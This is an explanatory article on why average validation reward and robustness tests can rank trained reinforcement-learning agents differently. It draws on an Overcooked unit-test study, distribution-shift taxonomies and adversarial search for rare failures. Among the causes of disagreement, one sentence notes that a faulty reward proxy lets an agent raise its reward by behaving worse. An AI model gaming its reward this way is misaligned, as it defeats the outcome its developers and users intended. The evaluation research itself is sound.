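# Why validation reward and robustness tests can disagree when evaluating trained agents, and what each metric shows

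## What validation reward and robustness tests measure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot simulator or a booking system, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how well things went. Over many attempts, it comes to prefer the actions that earned more reward. To find out whether the agent is fit for use, developers usually run it through many ordinary situations and take the average reward. Some also test it in situations they picked for being difficult or odd. The two kinds of result can disagree. The average can stay flat while the results in difficult situations improve or collapse, and a change to the training can raise one and lower the other.

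### Policies, episodes and reward

At every step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in most current systems it is a neural network. Agents built on language models also have a policy. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, treats the language model as the core of that policy, the part that turns instructions, documents and tool outputs into a next step.

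An episode is one complete run from a starting state to the end. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives a play of a game and a trip through a maze as examples. The sum of the rewards in an episode is called the return, but people often call it "reward" too, as in "validation reward". Sutton and Barto also argue that a goal should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how the agent should achieve it. For example, a chess program would be rewarded for winning but not for capturing a queen.

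An agent's training set is the collection of situations it practises on. Developers keep a separate validation set to compare agents after training. For an agent that works with people, the validation set may consist of partner models (programs that stand in for human teammates) that were not used in training. Deployment is the agent's actual use after this development, and the deployment distribution is how often each kind of situation comes up during that use.

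In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use Procgen, a suite of video games that generate each level from a seed number, to illustrate why some situations are kept out of training. Under the standard protocol, researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range of levels, so memorising the 200 helps little. At the time of the survey, much research still tested agents in exactly the environment they had trained in, and the resulting policies did badly when that environment changed even slightly.

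### Two averages with different contents

Suppose that c stands for one kind of situation, p(c) for its frequency in the validation set, and R(c) for the reward that the policy earns there on average. Validation reward is then

V = Σ p(c) · R(c)

with the sum running over all situations. Kirk and colleagues define an agent's expected return in the same way. Evaluators estimate it by running a finite number of episodes and taking the mean.

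A robustness score has a similar shape. An evaluator writes n tests, each with a starting situation and a statement of the correct behaviour. A test that is this concrete, with a pass or a fail as its result, is a unit test, a term that Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, took over from software engineering for agents in a cooking game. If s(i) is the share of attempts in which the agent passes test i, the score is

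T = (1/n) · Σ s(i)

Validation reward is an average over episodes and the robustness score is an average over tests, so an agent can score well on either one despite a bad result in a single episode or test.

Validation reward and robustness test scores can average over different situations and weight them differently. A validation set contains only situations that its makers sampled or recorded, so anything else has a weight of zero. A test can cover a situation that nobody has yet seen happen. The validation average weights each situation by its frequency, while a suite of n tests gives each test a weight of 1/n, whether the event it covers happens hourly or once a decade. A suite with five tests about misplaced objects and one about an unresponsive teammate therefore gives misplaced objects five times as much weight, even if the author didn't intend that.

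Large benchmarks involve the same kind of choice. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 training algorithms under 220 configurations of disturbance, such as altered friction or noisy sensors, and gave each task equal weight in the overall score. Algorithms designed for robustness outscored standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe, so the size of their overall lead depends on the benchmark's mix of mild and severe disturbances.

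The metrics can also differ in what counts as success. Reward usually measures an outcome, while a unit test usually checks a particular behaviour. An agent that blocks its partner's path for a few seconds and then moves may lose almost no reward and still fail the test. Chen and colleagues report a starker case from a task in which a robot arm handles a drawer. Two policies both reached 99.6% in task performance, but one stayed within the safety budget for the arm's joint limits in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

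Tests can also miss faults. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) covers 174 control programs for a simulated rolling mill. The program that did best in the original scenarios was brittle in altered ones. None of the study's 11 formal checks could detect this fault, because the program never overshot its target and no check required it to make progress.

Robustness can be measured as a share of tests passed, but some metrics use a worst case, a ratio or a gap instead. Classical work on robust reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues summarise, scores a policy on whichever altered environment it earns the least reward in. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. This ratio leaves out how good the agent was to begin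 with. An agent that completes 40% of tasks in both conditions gets a perfect 1, while an agent that drops from 90% to 81% gets 0.9, although it still completes about twice as many tasks under the altered conditions. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar objection to the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test reward, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Both the ratio and the gap are hard to interpret without the plain score next to them.

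### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B earn 100 points for each episode in which they complete their task and nothing when they fail. In ordinary situations, A always succeeds and averages 100 points, while B averages 97. On a robustness test made up of edge cases, which are rare situations that an agent should still handle, A always fails and B succeeds 60% of the time.

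If edge cases make up 1% of the validation set, A averages 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 and B averages 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × 60 = 96.63. A's validation reward is more than two points higher, so a developer who selects on this metric will choose A, even though it fails every edge case.

Neither number is wrong. Which agent is better in use depends on p, the frequency of edge cases in deployment. The agents are equal when

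100(1 − p) = 97(1 − p) + 60p

which simplifies to 3 = 63p, so p = 3/63, or about 4.8%. Below that frequency A earns more in use, and above it B does. In other words, B's three-point loss in ordinary situations is worth accepting once there is more than one edge case for every 20 ordinary ones.

| Edge cases as a share of all situations | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 97 |
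| 1% | 99 | 96.63 |
| 4.8% (break-even) | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 10% | 90 | 93.3 |
| 100% (the edge-case test) | 0 | 60 |

The last row shows how the two metrics are related. In this example, the robustness test is the same average as validation reward, but taken only over edge cases. No real deployment will consist entirely of edge cases, so the 60-point gap greatly overstates B's advantage in practice. The validation average is also misleading if edge cases are ten times as common among users as in the validation set.

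The calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If an edge-case failure does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, B's lead in edge cases is worth 600 points instead of 60, and the break-even frequency falls to 3/603, about 0.5%. B would then be the better choice even at the 1% edge-case frequency found in validation. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object that average success rates for language-model agents do not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files.

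Choosing between A and B therefore requires knowing at least two things that neither metric measures: how often edge cases occur in use and how much harm failures in them cause. The frequency of rare events is hard to estimate. Relying on B's score of 60 also means assuming that the edge cases in the test resemble the ones users will bring.

### Distribution shift

The ranking of the two agents reverses when edge cases rise from 1% of situations in validation to 10% in use, even though neither agent has changed. A difference between the situations in training or validation and those that come later is called a distribution shift. The frequencies of situations may change, as here, or entirely new situations may appear.

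Researchers have used the term for several different things, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter definition. They start from a single step of interaction, in which the environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and yields reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five parts:

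p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift happens when the process behind at least one of the parts changes. The starting states or the sensors may be different. The software or hardware that runs the policy may change, for instance when engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip. The environment may respond differently to the same action, or the same result may earn a different reward.

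Under this definition, a shift requires a change in the environment's process, not just in the scene. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce new observations without a shift, but if they start moving two cells per step, the process has changed. There may also be no shift when an agent fails in a state it never visited in training, because the environment may be the same and the agent may have seen too little of it.

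A shift can also be invisible in the agent's inputs. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now gives a mirror image. The agent observes "left" in 70% of episodes both before and after the change, so a developer who monitored only the observations would not notice the shift until the agent began to move.

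Each robustness test covers a particular change. In the experiments that Wibowo and colleagues ran and reviewed, the ranking of training methods varied with the part that changed, and no method was best under every change. They conclude that good results under one shift do not establish robustness to others. A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shift. Deployment can itself cause a shift because, as Knott and colleagues point out, people may behave differently once the agent is there.

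### How the two metrics can move

In the same example, edge cases make up 1% of validation. When developers change the agent, validation reward therefore changes by 0.99 times the change in ordinary performance plus 0.01 times the change in edge-case performance. The edge-case test measures only the change in edge-case performance.

A general gain in skill raises both metrics. If edge-case performance rises by 60 points and ordinary performance doesn't change, the test score rises by 60 but validation reward rises by only 0.6, a difference that random variation between episodes can easily hide. An improvement only in ordinary situations raises validation reward but not the test score. B scores 3 points lower than A in ordinary situations and 60 points higher in edge cases, so its validation reward is 2.37 lower and its test score is 60 higher. Knott and colleagues found all these patterns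 among their cooking agents.

Performance under ordinary conditions and performance under altered ones often rise and fall together, at least in the related field of image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary test images and accuracy on shifted ones across many models and many kinds of shift, though the correlation was weaker in some cases. The rolling-mill study found a similar pattern in control. Among 156 of its programs, the rankings in the original scenarios and in 42 altered ones had a correlation of 0.94. For a smaller group of 18 programs, it was 0.67. But the program at the top of the original ranking was the brittle one, so a high correlation across many programs doesn't guarantee that the one a developer would pick is robust.

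In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) catalogue the ways in which higher accuracy on ordinary images can fail to bring higher accuracy on shifted ones in image classifiers. Sometimes models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy differ widely on shifted images, because the training data did not determine which features a model should rely on. Sometimes the shift is so severe that every model does badly, whatever its ordinary accuracy. Sometimes the relation is inverse, as when a background appears with one class of object in the ordinary images and with another class in the shifted ones. Relying on that background makes a model more accurate on the ordinary images and less accurate on the shifted ones.

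Teney and colleagues observed the inverse pattern in classifiers of tissue images, and to varying degrees in four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier work missed it by comparing too narrow a range of models. The pattern disappeared from their own data when they plotted only the tissue classifiers with ten rounds of training together. Classifiers make one decision at a time, but an agent's actions also determine which situations it meets next, so the correlations may not be equally strong in agents.

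Validation reward and robustness tests can disagree for several reasons. A failure that happens once in a thousand episodes hardly changes the average reward, and a validation run of a few hundred episodes may not include it. An agent that has found one good way to earn reward has little incentive to try others, so it gets no practice in states off its usual path. Two policies can also earn the same reward when one of them relies on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in training and validation but is incidental to the task. Results can vary between runs, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on four tasks and always fails on a fifth. Finally, the reward may be a faulty proxy for the outcome people want, in which case an agent can raise its reward by behaving worse.

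## An experiment in Overcooked that compared the two metrics

Knott and colleagues evaluated the same trained agents by validation reward and by unit tests. Each agent played Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a stand-in for a human as its partner. The researchers changed the training in several ways and checked whether the two scores rose and fell together. Their first hypothesis was that the metrics would often disagree.

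Before settling on hand-written tests, the team let people play with the agents. The players varied so much that the team would have needed a huge sample to learn much from the games. Another option would have been a program that searches for situations in which the agent fails, but this is hard to set up in a cooperative game. A program with full control of the partner could keep it in front of the serving counter, and then the agent could not deliver any soup, however good it was.

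### The game and the four kitchens

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Its only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Two players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, and nothing else earns points.

The environment comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2019), which used it to show a weakness of self-play, in which an agent trains with itself as its partner. The self-play agents did very well with themselves, but with a program that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that program. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Knott's team therefore trained its agents with models of human players.

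An agent that trains with a fixed partner program can treat the partner as part of its environment. The partner's moves help determine what happens next, just as the rules of the game do. Training becomes an ordinary problem with one learner, and the agent looks for the best response to that particular partner. But a new partner changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which is one of the distribution shifts in the classification by Wibowo and colleagues.

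The agents worked in four kitchens. In Bottleneck, the cooks go back and forth through a corridor that fits only one cook at a time. Room is large, open and fairly easy. In Center Objects, the quickest route for moving things runs through the middle, where usually only one cook fits at a time. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, but it is hard to get around them to everything else.

All four kitchens were new because the team had used kitchens from the 2019 paper to develop its method for writing tests, and that method might have worked only in those kitchens.

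### From a situation to a unit test

An edge case in Overcooked can come from the kitchen or from the partner. Knott and colleagues sorted their tests into three categories. In one category, state tests, the right behaviour is roughly the same whoever the partner is. For example, if the partner is already holding a dish and the agent is best placed to fetch an onion for a pot, the agent should fetch one.

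In a partner test (the paper's term is "agent robustness"), the right behaviour depends on what the partner is like, but the agent doesn't need to remember earlier moves. In a memory test, the agent has to recognise what the partner is like from its past behaviour. For example, a player who has left the keyboard looks, at any single moment, just like one who is about to move.

| Category | Situation | Correct behaviour |
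|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object for the circumstances | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and keep playing |
| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Play as normal |
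| Partner | The partner is blocking the dispenser for an object the agent needs | Take that object from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Memory | The partner stays still | Take over its tasks |
| Memory | The partner moves at random | Take over its tasks |

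To write a test, the researchers started with a general situation, such as a partner who has stopped playing. They then reduced it to one or two concrete scenes in which the right behaviour would be obvious to a person with time to think, and set a time limit for the agent. They also watched trained agents play, played alongside them while behaving oddly on purpose, and turned the failures they found into more tests.

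Each situation needed several versions, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a trained network is less predictable than ordinary software, and moving an object irrelevant to the task can change what the agent does. Software engineers would normally write only one or two tests per situation.

The agent attempted each test 50 times, and its score on that test, s(i) in the formula for T, was the share of attempts that succeeded. If the agent's true success rate is one half, the standard error of this score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Small differences on a single test could therefore easily be due to chance, although averages over many tests vary less. The paper reports a separate average for each of the three categories, so the state tests don't dominate the results just because there are more of them.

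The team dropped situations in which more than one response was reasonable. If the partner in the onion example had been holding nothing, the agent could have fetched either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner liked to play. Leaving out such cases makes the scoring unambiguous, but it also removes many of the moments in which each cook has to guess what the other is about to do, which are common when people work together. Knott and colleagues suggest that later tests could accept any of several reasonable responses.

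### The partner models and the validation reward

The team built two kinds of partner model and used both in training and in validation.

The first kind came from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. To make the recordings, the researchers hired pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to play the game in each kitchen. They removed games in which the players seemed disengaged, which left 28 to 31 games per kitchen. They then split these into two groups with similar average reward and used one to make partners for training and the other to make partners for validation.

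A cloned model behaves like a person only in situations that resemble the recordings it learned from. A small mistake can take it into an unfamiliar situation, where its next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. An agent that trains with a clone may therefore get little sensible cooperation in unfamiliar situations.

The second kind was a hand-built planner, which the paper calls a Theory of Mind model, after the psychological term for reasoning about what others know and intend. At every time step, the planner lists the jobs that need doing, chooses one and picks a movement towards it. Its settings include how many jobs ahead it plans, whether it infers what its partner is doing, how often it pauses and how readily it steps aside. When the researchers fitted these settings to the human games, the chance of pausing at any time step was about 0.6, because people can't think and press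 keys fast enough to move at every step.

Validation reward was the agent's average reward over 20 partners, ten clones from the second group of recordings and ten planners. The researchers chose varied settings for the planners by hand and avoided overlap with the planners used in training. They offered this average as a baseline to compare with the unit tests, not as a measure of robustness.

An appendix gives both metrics, averaged over the four kitchens, for the partner models themselves rather than for the agents that trained with them. The figures cover the best clone in each kitchen and the planner whose settings best fitted the human games.

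| Partner model | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 71.8 |
| Fitted planner | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 77.7 |

The planner's reward was 5.9 points higher per game, which is about three extra soups in ten games at 20 points per soup. On the state tests, the planner succeeded almost four times as often. The other program usually fails to deal with an object left on a counter or a useless item in its hands, but someone who saw only the rewards would think the two programs were almost equally skilled.

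This is the largest gap between the metrics for which the paper gives exact numbers, but some of it follows from how the programs work. A planner goes through the list of jobs wherever it is, while a clone can rely only on its recordings. The gap is good evidence that agents with similar rewards can have very different abilities, but weaker evidence about how often this happens among agents trained by reinforcement learning.

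The researchers also used a planner to check that the tests were passable. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of state tests, 95% of partner tests and 75% of memory tests. They had expected it to do poorly on the memory tests because it keeps no record of the game, except that it moves randomly when it has been stuck for a while. They took the high scores as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour. But the 75% also means that an agent can pass most memory tests without using memory, perhaps because a cook that always does the next necessary job will cover for an idle partner anyway. A high score on the memory tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent has worked out what its partner is like.

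### The changes to training

All the agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and had recurrent networks, which give an agent memory by carrying information from one time step to the next. Training continued until the reward had not improved for five million time steps. In the simplest version, the agent trained with a single clone. The researchers then tried three kinds of change.

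One approach, "diverse starts", began each training episode from a state that two people had reached in a recorded game. The team had noticed that trained agents could fail when someone left irrelevant dishes on the counters, and attributed this to a lack of practice in situations off the agents' usual path. The recordings contained many such situations. Practising them might not help, though, because an agent and a person might get into different situations from those that two people get into.

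A second change replaced the clone with a planner. The researchers expected this to improve the agent's performance on state tests, because the planner would keep acting sensibly in situations where the clone did not.

The last change was to train the agent with a population of partners. The program picked one at random for each episode. A population could consist of clones, planners or a mixture. The clones all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The planners had different settings, so they differed much more from one another. An agent that can remember a partner's earlier moves may be able to work out which partner it has and adapt.

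### Where the metrics disagreed

With diverse starts, robustness test scores rose in all but one combination of test category and partner type, while validation reward stayed level or fell. A developer choosing by validation reward would have rejected diverse starts or seen no benefit in them, even though the test results favored adopting them.

 The paper likens this to a trade-off known from image classification, where training against deliberately misleading images can lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

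In both of the team's write-ups, test scores generally went up and reward did not. The exact pattern is hard to determine because the results appear as charts and the write-ups describe them differently. The full paper reports gains on state and partner tests, with reward flat for agents trained with clones and lower for agents trained with planners. A shorter conference version by Knott and colleagues reports gains on state and memory tests, with reward flat for agents with one partner and lower for those with 20.

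The two metrics also disagreed when agents were trained with a single planner instead of a single clone. Without diverse starts, agents trained with a planner did better on state tests than those trained with a clone, but their validation reward was nearly identical. They did about as well or worse on the other measures. Knott and colleagues infer that training with the planner helped the agent cope with more situations but made it somewhat less capable in the average one. These effects could cancel out in the reward.

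Once both groups trained with diverse starts, the planner's advantage on state tests disappeared. The researchers speculate that the planner had helped only by giving agents some of the practice in unusual situations that diverse starts provide. If so, a developer with recordings of human games gains nothing on these tests from also building a planner.

The two metrics disagreed in the opposite direction for mixed populations. The researchers compared a population of 20 clones with one of ten clones and ten planners, and all the agents trained with diverse starts. The mixed population produced a significantly higher validation reward, but test scores stayed about the same. Scores were slightly better on partner tests and slightly worse on memory tests, and the researchers had no explanation for these small differences. They had predicted that a mixture would do better than either type alone,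 but on the tests it did no better than clones.

The reward was probably higher because the validation set was also half clones and half planners. Agents from the mixed population had practised with both types, though not with the same individual models, while agents from the all-clone population first played with planners in validation. The reward correctly showed that the mixture made agents better partners for planners. The agent's users will be people, so how much of the gain would carry over to them depends on how closely the planners resemble people.

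### Where the metrics agreed

Replacing a single clone with a population of clones raised both validation reward and test scores. Using a population of planners instead of a single planner left both unchanged or lowered both. Knott and colleagues count this agreement between the metrics as evidence against their first hypothesis, but they also consider it unsurprising when a change affects general skill.

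They were more puzzled that the two kinds of population had opposite effects. They suggested that the planners differed so much from one another that the agent could not learn to play well with all of them, and that a larger network or longer training might fix this. To investigate, they trained 20 more agents, each with one of the 20 planners, in a kitchen called Counter Circuit. The agents varied widely on both metrics, and ranking them by partner-test score often gave a different order from ranking them by reward.

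The researchers read the wide spread as support for the idea that too much variety in the population does harm. The same spread would also appear if some planners were simply poor training partners. All the metrics slowly improved as the researchers enlarged the planner populations, up to 500 models, which fits the variety explanation less easily. It doesn't refute that explanation, because a larger population may cover the same range of behaviour more densely without widening it. No planner-only population came close to the populations that contained clones.

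### How far the results hold

The researchers trained agents five times per condition, each time with a different random seed, and their charts show the mean and standard error across the runs. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about two for a large sample. Large differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than small ones. The researchers call their conclusions about particular training techniques preliminary and put more weight on the general finding that unit tests can provide information that the reward does not.

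Averaging over four kitchens also hides some exceptions. The mixed population's reward advantage over clones came solely from Bottleneck, a kitchen with a narrow corridor. In Center Pots, diverse starts lowered the partner-test score of agents trained with a planner. And although clones and planners were about equal overall as single partners once training used diverse starts, the planner was slightly better on state tests in Room and Center Objects and worse in Bottleneck.

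These exceptions make the disagreement between the metrics harder to predict, but they don't remove it. In a fifth kitchen, a developer could reasonably expect reward and test scores to diverge after some change in training, but would be much less certain which change would cause this and in which direction. Each agent also trained for only one kitchen, and Knott and colleagues suggest that real robustness would require training across different layouts. Later Overcooked research studied this question.

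The study did not track how its agents performed in use with real people, so it can show that the metrics rank training methods differently, but not which ranking a developer should trust.

Knott and colleagues stress on their conference poster that none of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. A planner had done far better, so the low scores were not due to impossible tests. The researchers also warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, because it may still fail in ways nobody thought to test for.

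In a later master's thesis, Ruhdorfer ran the same kind of tests on newer agents in two other kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Many Orders. The best agents passed 84% of the partner tests and 84% of the memory tests, well above the previous best. The best result on state tests was 61%. The newer methods focus on training with varied partners, which may be why they helped less when the difficulty came from the kitchen.

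Ruhdorfer also tested an agent that acted at random. It failed every test in Asymmetric Advantages, but in Many Orders it passed 53% of the partner tests. Several trained agents scored about the same there, so passing half of those tests did not demonstrate skill. Random movement may be enough to get a cook out of its partner's way. A random agent takes little compute to run and shows what an agent can score without skill, just as the planner showed how high a score was possible.

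Reward and tests also disagree elsewhere in the thesis. Ruhdorfer measured reward with Knott's planners as partners. In Many Orders, the agent with the highest reward earned 333 points and passed 77% of the partner tests, while another agent earned only 116 points but passed 84% of them. The first agent did clearly better on the state and memory tests, so the disagreement was limited to the partner tests. The weakest agents did badly on nearly everything.

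Another research group had trained the high-reward agent, using its own population of partners. When Ruhdorfer trained a new agent by the same method with a newly generated population, the reward with the planners fell from 333 to 116 in Many Orders. The state-test score fell from 53% to 38% and the memory-test score from 74% to 64%. Ruhdorfer attributes the difference to chance variation in the partner population. The reported spread around each reward was only about 4 or 5 points, so repeated runs with the same partners would not have revealed that a new population could lower the reward by more than 200.

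## Rare failures that an average does not reveal

Suppose an agent earns 100 points in almost every episode, but one episode in 110,000 ends in a failure that loses 11 million points. Its true average is about zero, because the rare loss cancels its other earnings. A validation run of 1,000 episodes will almost always give an average of exactly 100. About one run in 110 will include the failure, and its average will be about −10,900.

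The cost in this example is invented, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured the failure rate in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. They also give the example of a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

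### How many episodes it takes to see a failure

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/110,000 and n = 1,000, this is 0.9%.

An evaluator who has seen no failures can also work backwards to find how high the failure rate could still be. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

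p ≈ 3/n

| Episodes | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1 in 110,000 | 95% upper limit on the rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 110,000 | 63% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 330,000 | 95% | 1 in 110,000 |

An agent could therefore complete 1,000 episodes without failing even if its failure rate were about 330 times the humanoid's. It would take about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fail at least once, and its entire training took fewer than 300,000.

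The same rule applies to robustness tests. Knott and colleagues ran each of their Overcooked tests 50 times, so an agent that passed every attempt could still have a failure rate of about 6% on that test.

The rule also holds only if episodes are independent. Knott's validation set contained 20 partner models. If one partner in 30 reliably caused an agent to fail, about half of all sets of 20 would include no such partner, and playing more games with those same 20 would not reveal the failure.

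Large losses make the average itself harder to estimate. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of episodes that is enough to keep the estimate from being too optimistic by more than ε, with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ a² · ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here a is the difference between the highest and lowest possible result. If results lie between 0 and 100, about 600 episodes are enough for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. A possible loss of 11 million points makes the range 110,000 times as wide, and the formula then requires about 7 trillion episodes. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular agent may need fewer. Still, a sample size that works for ordinary scores can be far too small when a single episode can produce a huge loss.

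### Averaging only the worst episodes

One way to give bad episodes more influence is to average only those. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average result in the worst share α of cases. If q(u) is the result that a share u of episodes fall at or below, then

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

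Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example face edge cases in 1% of episodes. A fails in every edge case but nowhere else, while B fails in 3% of ordinary situations and 40% of edge cases. A success still scores 100 points and an ordinary failure 0, but an edge-case failure now does four times as much damage as an ordinary one, so it scores −300, which is 400 points below a success.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
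|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96 | 95.4 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 8.6 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −300 | −120 |
| Worst case | −300 | −300 |

A has the better mean. It also does better in the worst 5%, because that group includes B's many ordinary failures. B is clearly better in the worst 1%. The worst case is the same for both agents, so it doesn't show that B reaches it less often. The choice of α therefore partly determines which agent is judged better.

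CVaR needs a reward that distinguishes severe failures from mild ones. If every failure scored zero and every success 100, CVaR and the mean would both depend only on how often an agent fails, so CVaR could never reverse the ranking by mean.

A measure of the worst episodes can only reflect failures that are in the sample. The worst 1% of 1,000 episodes is ten episodes, so the estimate is noisy, and a failure that happens once in 110,000 episodes will be missing from about 99% of runs of that size. To learn about such a failure, an evaluator has to find more examples of it.

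### Searching with weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues looked for failures in two simulations. In one, an agent drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid started in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres.

Their method relies on a program that predicts, from the starting situation, how likely the agent is to fail. Training such a predictor normally takes many examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. Each record contained the starting situation, how far along training was and whether the agent had failed. For the humanoid, it also included how much random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions. They left out records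 from the very beginning of training, when the agents failed all the time.

To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of ordinary starting situations, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. It runs the agent only in the situation with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. The predictor can rate thousands of situations in far less time than the simulator takes to run them.

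| Median over five agents | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the situations where the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this method needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one agent, which had learned to handle all of those situations but still failed in others.

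#### From a search to a failure rate

The search deliberately picked dangerous starts, so finding a failure in 33 episodes doesn't mean the agent fails once in 33 episodes of ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues estimated the ordinary rate through importance sampling, which oversamples situations where failure is likely and then weights each result to correct for the oversampling.

The procedure draws an ordinary start x and keeps it with probability a(x), which is higher when the predicted risk is higher. It runs the agent only from the starts it keeps. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

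(A/n) · Σ C(i)/a(x(i))

where C(i) is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and A is the average of a(x) over ordinary starts. Computing A requires only the predictor, so it costs very little.

Suppose 1% of starts are difficult, and the agent fails in 1% of those but never in easy ones. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. The evaluator keeps every difficult start and 1% of the easy ones, so the fraction of starts kept is A = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. About half of the kept starts are difficult, and the agent fails in about one run in 199. Multiplying 1/199 by 0.0199 gives the true rate of one in 10,000.

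The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being kept. But a poor predictor can make the estimate very unstable. In the example, a failure from an easy start would count 100 times as much as one from a difficult start. If the predictor fails to predict a whole kind of failure, most estimates will be too low and a few will be much too high.

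The best probability of keeping a starting condition is proportional to the square root of its true failure risk, not to the risk itself. The same start can end well or badly, so the evaluator also has to run some starts of moderate risk.

Estimating a failure rate takes much more work than finding one failure, because the sample has to cover all the ways the agent fails. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000.

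#### Choosing among agents

Uesato and colleagues then used both methods to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed once by the end of the evaluation, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. The predictor-based method selected a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

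The last version was not the most reliable. Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, but in this experiment the failure rate went up and down. When failures are rare, training provides little feedback about them. A developer who kept the version with the highest reward could therefore discard a safer one with no sign of it in validation.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor can misjudge the final agent's overall risk and still be useful. If all risks fell by the same factor during training, the same starts would remain the most dangerous, and the search would work just as well. But if the final agent fails in a new way that its predecessors never showed, their records are little help. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running random testing alongside the search and using the random-testing estimate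 if random testing finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

### Failures that an opponent creates

These searches all stayed within the ordinary range of tracks and poses. An opponent can steer an agent into situations that rarely occur in ordinary episodes, and then even an exact failure rate for ordinary episodes does not predict how often the agent will fail.

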